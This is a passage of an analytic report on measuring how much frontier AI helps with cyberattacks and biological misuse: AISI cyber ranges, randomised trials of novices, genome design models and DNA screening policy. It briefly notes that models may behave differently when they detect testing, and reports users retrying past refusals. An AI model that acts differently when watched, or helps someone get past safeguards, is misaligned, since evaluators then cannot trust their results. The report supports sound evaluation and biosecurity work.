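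AISI plots the best models' horizons against time to calculate how quickly the horizons double. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend.

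The speed of improvement is more certain than the exact figures. When AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate tests of software tasks by METR, a research non-profit. But only six of AISI's own tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six.

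The tests have also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

An 80% success rate is also a stricter standard than many attackers need when they can easily retry. A model can usually complete longer tasks at a lower success rate, such as 20%. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an attacker who gets only one chance because a failure would alert the target.

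### Attacks on simulated networks

Real intrusions require many steps in a row, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which testers can measure attacks safely. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" includes industrial control technology. "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range, has stronger protections and no planted way through.

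| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May 2026) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
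| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 30% of its attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the April version could not finish, and this makes a real improvement more likely. AISI received the newer version as a later *checkpoint*, a saved state of a model still in development, so a test of one checkpoint may underestimate the model that a company eventually releases.

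These ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended network because the model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it is not penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against strong defences.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs and notes that an unrelated technical fault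 cut one short.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, which is the headline figure. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI saw both models form theories about unfamiliar problems, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

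The test still differed from a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. It had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had to disable one of the network's protections for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the runs show what the models could do once partly inside the network, but not whether they could break in. The error does not easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

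Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Haigh also cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expected them to have abilities comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. If he is right, attackers will soon have similarly capable models without safeguards, as in the test.

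### What the scores leave out

Some features of these tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI's token limits and simple scaffold lower the scores, and Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. But testers often remove safeguards that ordinary users would face, which makes the public version look more dangerous than it is.

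Leaked questions can raise scores without any gain in ability. If a test or the research behind it was on the internet when a developer trained the model, the model may remember the answers. SecureBio keeps several of its tests private for this reason among others, and LabBench uses records that models are unlikely to have seen. OpenAI went further in a test called Bio-Probe, asking a model to predict the results of 21 experiments that academics had run but not yet made public (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). However, outsiders cannot check whether the questions in a private test are fair or the answers right.

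A test is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, as on AISI's narrow tasks. A saturated test can no longer show which of two strong models is more capable, or how much harder a problem either could solve. It also no longer provides evidence that models lack a dangerous ability. Models' failures on The Last Ones gave AISI some evidence that they could not carry out a long attack alone, until Mythos Preview succeeded. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, so testers may struggle to write hard tests as fast as models improve.

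The biology and chemistry tests include no physical work. A model does not have to handle a pipette, keep a sample free of contamination or notice that a culture looks wrong. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's published account of the model's abilities and risks, includes an evaluation of a complete laboratory workflow with harmless organisms, but Turner notes that the model carried it out in simulation. A simulation executes the model's instructions exactly, whereas a novice may misread them or lack the dexterity to follow them.

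The tests also don't show how much the results depend on the user. Testers write clear questions and include the relevant facts and images, but a novice may not know which details matter, may ask about the wrong problem, or may give up after a bad answer. An expert might get more out of a model than any fixed test does, by correcting its mistakes and giving it hints like those in the LabBench experiment. Measuring either effect requires trials in which people use the models.

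## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI, then compare how the two groups do. Unlike a benchmark, a trial shows what people can do with a model's help, and whether similar people do as well with the internet alone.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. The cybersecurity training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 teams that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI and less skilled teams did worse with it. But the teams were not assigned at random, so weak teams may have turned to AI because they were struggling, and strong ones may have had more time to set up their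 agents. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so any remaining gap comes from AI or luck.

AI is harder to test in a controlled trial than a drug. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may update its AI model halfway through. Search engines now show AI answers, so researchers struggle to keep AI away from the comparison group. People also get better at using AI, so results from last year's volunteers may not apply to this year's users. The researchers expected three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

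### The first planning studies

Two studies from early 2024 tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest studied 36 experts, students and novices. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than plans made without AI, and plans made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant, so both could easily be due to chance. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With AI, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

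RAND's participants used public versions of the models and lost time when the models refused requests, while OpenAI used a research version that refused less often. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and neither study included laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of work.

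An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which ran without safety classifiers. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

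Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, using harmless materials. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus formed the "core" sequence, which stood in for making a virus. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials but gave no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method and work out what they needed, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

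| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues registered the last row in advance as their main result. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence.

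The other results slightly favour AI. People with AI did better at four of the five tasks, though the gap in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gap was significant: 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, against 62.5% of those without. This is weaker evidence than it would be if growing cells had been the only task and had been analysed in only one way. But people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

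AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress without helping more of them finish. This fits the "reduced friction" version of the argument better than the claim that AI can replace an expert.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This gives some support to the view that tacit knowledge matters, since a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

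### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence, so luck could easily have changed the result. If two more people with AI had finished, the group with AI would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6% for the group without it.

For the main result, the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could be anywhere between about 1.6% and 17%. We therefore cannot tell from the trial whether AI made novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

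Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the sequence without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. They also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so they may or may not have overestimated how much AI helps.

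To get a more precise figure, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. This is stronger evidence than the nine completions because it uses many more successes and failures. But it is weaker than a result planned in advance, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

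The same model estimated a gain of 1.32 times for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore does not support applying the earlier arithmetic to the three core tasks, where multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would almost triple the chance of finishing.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide their work. They also did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of them, so finishing all three was easier than completing a whole project. But participants could not ask another person for help, even on an internet forum, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined person might spend longer learning to use the models well. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can comment on a photograph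 of an experiment. Still, people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not have been enough.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND found that the models' advice was often wrong. They also used the participants' laboratory notebooks to see how much of the failure the wrong advice might explain.

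Rodriguez and colleagues focused on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group did worse. Before starting the work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and a method that would work with them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so AI should have been particularly useful for them.

By the new count, 33 of the 77 people with AI used the right materials in their last attempt. Of those 33, 29 also used a workable method, and 12 of the 29 completed the task. The original analysis had suggested that the difficulty was in the hands-on work, because 60 people requested materials and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many of the 56 people had requested several wrong materials along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that some then used the wrong ones.

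This lowers the estimate of how hard the physical work was. On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had planned correctly succeeded (21%), but on the new count it was 12 of 29 (41%). If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet.

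That figure is probably too high. People who worked out the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might have succeeded less often even with a correct plan. A lack of practical skill could also explain many failures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. These numbers also don't show that AI caused the mistakes. People without AI had to make the same choices, and in Hong and colleagues' original count, the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

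Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had hindered participants most. The newer models also handled badly written questions much better, which matters because novices tend to write them. The researchers concluded that a new trial might show more uplift. Their work shows that the advice has improved, but it does not show how many more novices would succeed with it.

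No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. One reason is that such trials take a long time. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR, reports that it occupied four people for over a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. By the time the results came out in February 2026, many users had already replaced the models it tested. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the same author gives for one well-known biology benchmark, but testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, whereas repeating a trial requires new participants.

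### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, seemed to point the other way. It found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). SecureBio collaborated on the study with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

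The participants worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI.

On four of the tests, the researchers also compared novices who had AI with experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices scored higher on three of the four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, and might have done better with more time.

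The comparison between novices is stronger but also has weaknesses. All the results on written questions come from the same ten people, and the researchers alternated their access to AI in a fixed order rather than at random. Everyone knew when they were using AI, so some may have tried less hard without it. A few found some of the test questions online. These weaknesses do not look large enough to explain a fourfold difference, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

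A large ratio can also go with a low score. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times. That was above the experts' average but well below the score that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the novices could use, had achieved by itself.

On other tests too, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. So the novices were making the models' answers worse, perhaps by leaving out part of the question or rejecting good advice. They would score higher on these tests just by trusting the model more. Doing so would be riskier in a laboratory, where Active Site's participants followed confident advice that was wrong.

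Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dual-use potential despite the models' safeguards. Scale AI wrote in its own summary that refusals did not appear to matter much. These findings reflect participants' own impressions of safeguards from 2025, and some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better than most people at getting answers.

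### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models cannot explain the gap between their results.

The main difference is what counted as success. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants only had to submit a correct answer. In the laboratory, they also had to act on it, notice when something went wrong and try again. A model that greatly improves answers may therefore improve laboratory results only a little.

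Participants also received the problems in different forms. In the computer study, a novice could pass an expert's question to a model almost unchanged, whereas Active Site's participants received only a goal and had to work out what to ask.

The internet was also a better alternative to AI for laboratory work than for written questions, because people could watch someone else do the work online. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, so a fourfold gain in the success rate was impossible. Much larger gains are possible on expert-level written questions, because a novice with a search engine can answer few of them.

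The two studies are compatible if AI mainly improves knowledge and planning. Zhang and colleagues would then have measured the work where AI helps most, while Active Site also measured the work where it helped least. Active Site's laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice could have made in 2025. Zhang and colleagues' computer study is more relevant to someone who already has laboratory skills and needs advice on an unfamiliar problem, although it did not test such people.

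### Trials by developers and governments

AI companies run their own trials before releasing models, and these usually assess written plans. In Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, AI noticeably improved novices' plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also note that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants.

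Anthropic has since tested experts as well. On a written task about reconstructing a virus, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Another trial, of Claude Mythos Preview (released in 2026), had 33 participants. Experts with AI earned 64% of the available credit and those without it earned 37%, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

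These results support the view that AI also helps skilled people, which most novice trials cannot test. They are hard for outsiders to check, because the company that sells the model designs the trial and decides what to report. Paskov and colleagues note that published accounts often leave out important details of the method for safety reasons, citing Anthropic as an example. Meta has disclosed less. It says it ran a novice trial for its Llama 4 model but gives no figures.

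The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported larger effects than Active Site found. In December 2025 it said that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI checked in a laboratory whether such plans were workable. The result is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, and it also concerns what people could write. But AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help. That is evidence against treating the Active Site result as a firm limit, although internal studies are much harder to assess than published ones.

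Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller American trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave ten novices a complex laboratory procedure, with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the trial had too few participants to establish whether o1 helped. They argue that watching people work with AI is still useful because it shows where a safeguard could limit misuse.

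None of these trials tested the skills needed to make a chemical weapon. Active Site mentions chemical synthesis only as a possible subject for future work. Hersman and Nelson's complaint that the field neglects chemical weapons therefore applies to trials at least as much as to benchmarks.

### Cyber novices

AISI also commissioned RAND to run a trial on hacking, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND tested 157 people, some of them novices and others with a technical background. All of them attempted simulated attacks, each made up of several linked challenges. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

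For complete attacks, most of the differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance.

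AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave people some basic skills and enough motivation to carry on. This resembles the Active Site result, where people with AI got further but did not finish more often. Early help affects the number of attackers as well as their success rate, because someone who gets past the first obstacle is less likely to give up. Hack The Box instead found the largest gains among experienced teams, but its teams used agents and were not assigned at random.

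Safeguards slowed some people down in this trial. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The same models might therefore have helped more without safeguards.

The result was out of date within a month of its publication in May 2026. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs on a computer, using models available in April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Almost all the participants in the earlier trial had failed the harder challenges, even though they had eight hours and half of them had a chatbot's help.

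In this second study, the researchers ran the agent themselves. They gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. At least once, a model used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, so not every solution began from scratch. No one was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, which is plausible, but they did not test any novices.

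Because an agent does most of the hacking itself, a trial comparing novices with and without one on these challenges would largely measure whether they could install it and describe what they wanted. The biology trials have lost relevance more slowly, because novices in a laboratory still have to do the physical work.

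## Experiments with AI models that design molecules, proteins and genomes

The Active Site trial tested whether chatbots could help novices carry out known laboratory procedures. Design models raise the separate possibility that AI could produce a molecule, protein or genome nobody has seen before. Only a laboratory experiment can show whether such a design works, and two well-known studies of harmful designs were deliberately limited to computer work.

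### How a design model works

A design model learns patterns from many existing examples, such as protein sequences, and generates new candidates that follow similar patterns. A second program, the predictor, estimates how well each candidate would do a particular job. Researchers then make and test the candidates with the best scores.

Predictors' mistakes matter most when working designs are rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and a predictor accepts 90% of the working ones and 1% of the rest. From 100,000 candidates, it will accept 90 that work and 999 that don't. Only about 8% of the accepted candidates work, even though the predictor classifies 99% of all candidates correctly. Predictors also tend to be less reliable for candidates unlike those in their training data, which is a problem when the aim is to find something new.

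Even a design that works in a test tube is far from being a weapon, because someone still has to produce enough of it and deliver it to the victims. The predictor's score doesn't account for either step.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, used a model to propose harmful molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that software predicted would be toxic, though the researchers made none of them.

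The experiment showed that software for finding medicines is dual use, and that proposing candidates is no longer the slow part of the work. Nobody tested the 40,000 molecules, so it did not show how many were poisonous. Critics also pointed out that an attacker with a list of molecules would still have to make one and release it. This objection is strong for chemical weapons, because effective poisons already exist. Aum Shinrikyo's difficulty was releasing its nerve agent, and thousands of alternatives would not have solved that problem.

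### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

A team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, did make what its models designed. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's work with bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Science News covered the results in *AI generated its first working genome* in September 2025, before other scientists had reviewed them, and the journal *Science* published them in August 2026.

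The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA instead of text. Their template was a phage called ΦX174, whose genome has 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA. The models generated thousands of genomes, and the researchers used software to filter out the ones that looked unlikely to work. They made nearly 300 of the rest and tested them in the laboratory. Sixteen, or about 5%, produced working phages.

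Much of the work was filtering the models' output. Brian Hie, who led the research, said the model "still definitely hallucinates", according to IFLScience's *In a world first scientists used AI to generate a genome*. When the team first asked the models for phage-like DNA, a standard program classified between 19% and 38% of the results as viral, compared with at least 89% of natural phage sequences. Even a sequence that looks right can fail, because a single mutation can stop a genome from working.

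The 16 phages differed from all known natural ones. One used a protein from a distantly related phage to package its DNA, and electron microscope images confirmed that the protein was in place. Some of the phages grew about as well as natural ones. A mixture of the designed phages quickly overcame resistance to ΦX174 in two strains of bacteria, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not. Doctors might one day use such mixtures against infections that no longer respond to other treatments.

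The experiment alone doesn't support a warning as strong as the one in Scientific American, which reported that the advance could lead to new drugs but might also "pose immense danger to human health". Phages do not infect people, and these attacked only the harmless strain of *E. coli* the team had chosen as their target. ΦX174 is also unusually small and well understood, and its genome was the first DNA genome that scientists sequenced in full. King and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to larger phages and to more complex genetic systems in bacteria, but these are still very different from human viruses.

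Testing would be another obstacle. The team could see whether a phage killed bacteria in a dish, so they could try hundreds of designs and discard the 95% that failed. Finding out whether a virus would make people ill and spread between them is far harder. Someone with 300 designs for a human virus might be unable to tell which few worked, if any did.

The result still matters because earlier AI designs involved single proteins or small groups of genes. All the parts of a complete genome have to work together, and before this experiment nobody knew whether a model could design a whole genome that worked. The success against resistant bacteria is also dual use. Phage treatments need to overcome bacterial defences, but biosecurity researchers fear that someone might one day make a human pathogen that can overcome people's defences.

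### Which tools cause concern

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 advanced biological AI tools for dual-use potential and dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of them, or 23%, were rated "Red", which indicates high concern. Several of the 13 could help with tasks such as predicting mutations. RAND worries that malicious actors could use tools of this type to engineer pathogens that evade immunity or cause a pandemic. It has since set up the observatory to follow up the original index.

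The ratings are judgements about what a tool might enable, and RAND did not try to make anything harmful with the tools. The 23% also applies only to the advanced tools in the index, so the share among all biological tools is probably lower. The same abilities make the tools valuable, because they can provide insights that used to take years of experiments and so could speed up drug and vaccine development (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

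Controlling how these tools are developed would be difficult. A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that many research groups in different countries build biological tools, so voluntary agreements among developers are less likely to work. Some proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. GovAI warns that such rules could miss risky biological tools, because nobody knows how closely a tool's capabilities are related to the computing power used to train it.

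### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Many biosecurity specialists therefore concentrate on the later stage, when someone turns a genome from text on a computer into DNA. Laboratories usually order that DNA from specialist companies, which check the orders in a process called *DNA synthesis screening*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer seems suspicious, then fills, delays or rejects the order.

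The practice of screening nucleic acid orders grew out of a 2002 experiment in which scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse and had developed screening software for voluntary use by the mid-2000s. Many large suppliers now screen their orders, but others do not.

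An attacker can get around voluntary screening by finding one supplier that doesn't check orders. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so rules in any one country don't apply to much of the market.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to achieve by 2030. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily. Its remaining goal is to keep it hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through, because that information would be valuable to an attacker if 20% of suppliers still did not screen.

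### AI-designed proteins that escaped screening

Screening software checks for resemblance to known threats, so it might miss an AI design that could do the same harm without resembling them. Researchers led by Microsoft tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available design software to rewrite hazardous proteins in ways that might keep their structure and function. They produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and ran them through the screening programs that suppliers use.

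Some of the programs could not reliably detect the variants. Before publishing, the researchers warned the people who could fix the problem, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a patch, which then went to DNA suppliers around the world. The patched programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

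Like Urbina and colleagues, the researchers worked entirely by computer simulation and made none of the proteins, so they found a gap in the software but did not show that it would have missed anything dangerous. Some of the variants it missed may not have worked, and the 97% depends on a computer's estimate of which ones would. Three per cent of a large number of designs is still a lot, although someone trying to exploit them would not know which were harmful.

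The patch dealt with the design methods of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on SecureBio's screening test suggests that general-purpose agents can now cause similar problems. Monrad and colleagues therefore expect many current screening methods to need further patches. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that somebody has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them.

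### The American rules of November 2026

The United States has started to make screening compulsory. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that a framework from April 2024 had already told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its rules. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, therefore simplifies slightly when it presents the new policy as turning a voluntary practice into a requirement for the first time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and the replacement came 15 months late.

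Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the policy with the 2024 framework:

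| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of screening | Suppliers vouched for themselves | NIST verifies the screening software and red-teams it |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules covered their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that verified screening has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | The framework asked suppliers to report them | The screening service also reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

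A violation can end a university's funding immediately and bar it from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. The government will phase in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would make misuse harder. But Esvelt thinks the 50-nucleotide cut-off leaves a gap, and Monrad and colleagues are working on ways to screen shorter sequences. Endy doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories. She also pointed out that scientists can alter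 DNA in many ways without ordering it.

The largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that has customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen them all, as Esvelt hopes, but one that sells only to customers without it saves money by not screening. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so for now the policy protects against one mainly where suppliers apply it more widely than they must.

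Congress could close this gap, and both chambers have bipartisan bills. NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier and has NIST test the screening software against AI-designed sequences. The idea has unusually wide support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA companies. Both groups have commercial reasons to sign, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose business to cheaper rivals that don't, and, as ChinaTalk notes, AI developers would bear very little of the cost, which falls mostly on DNA suppliers.

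Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep selling to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

### Who can use these tools

So far, the impressive results have come from specialists. King and colleagues tried six widely used gene-finding programs, but none could identify all 11 genes in ΦX174, so the team wrote its own program. Hie described one later stage of the phage work as "actually quite simple", but he was speaking of trained scientists in an equipped laboratory, not of novices like those in the Active Site trial.

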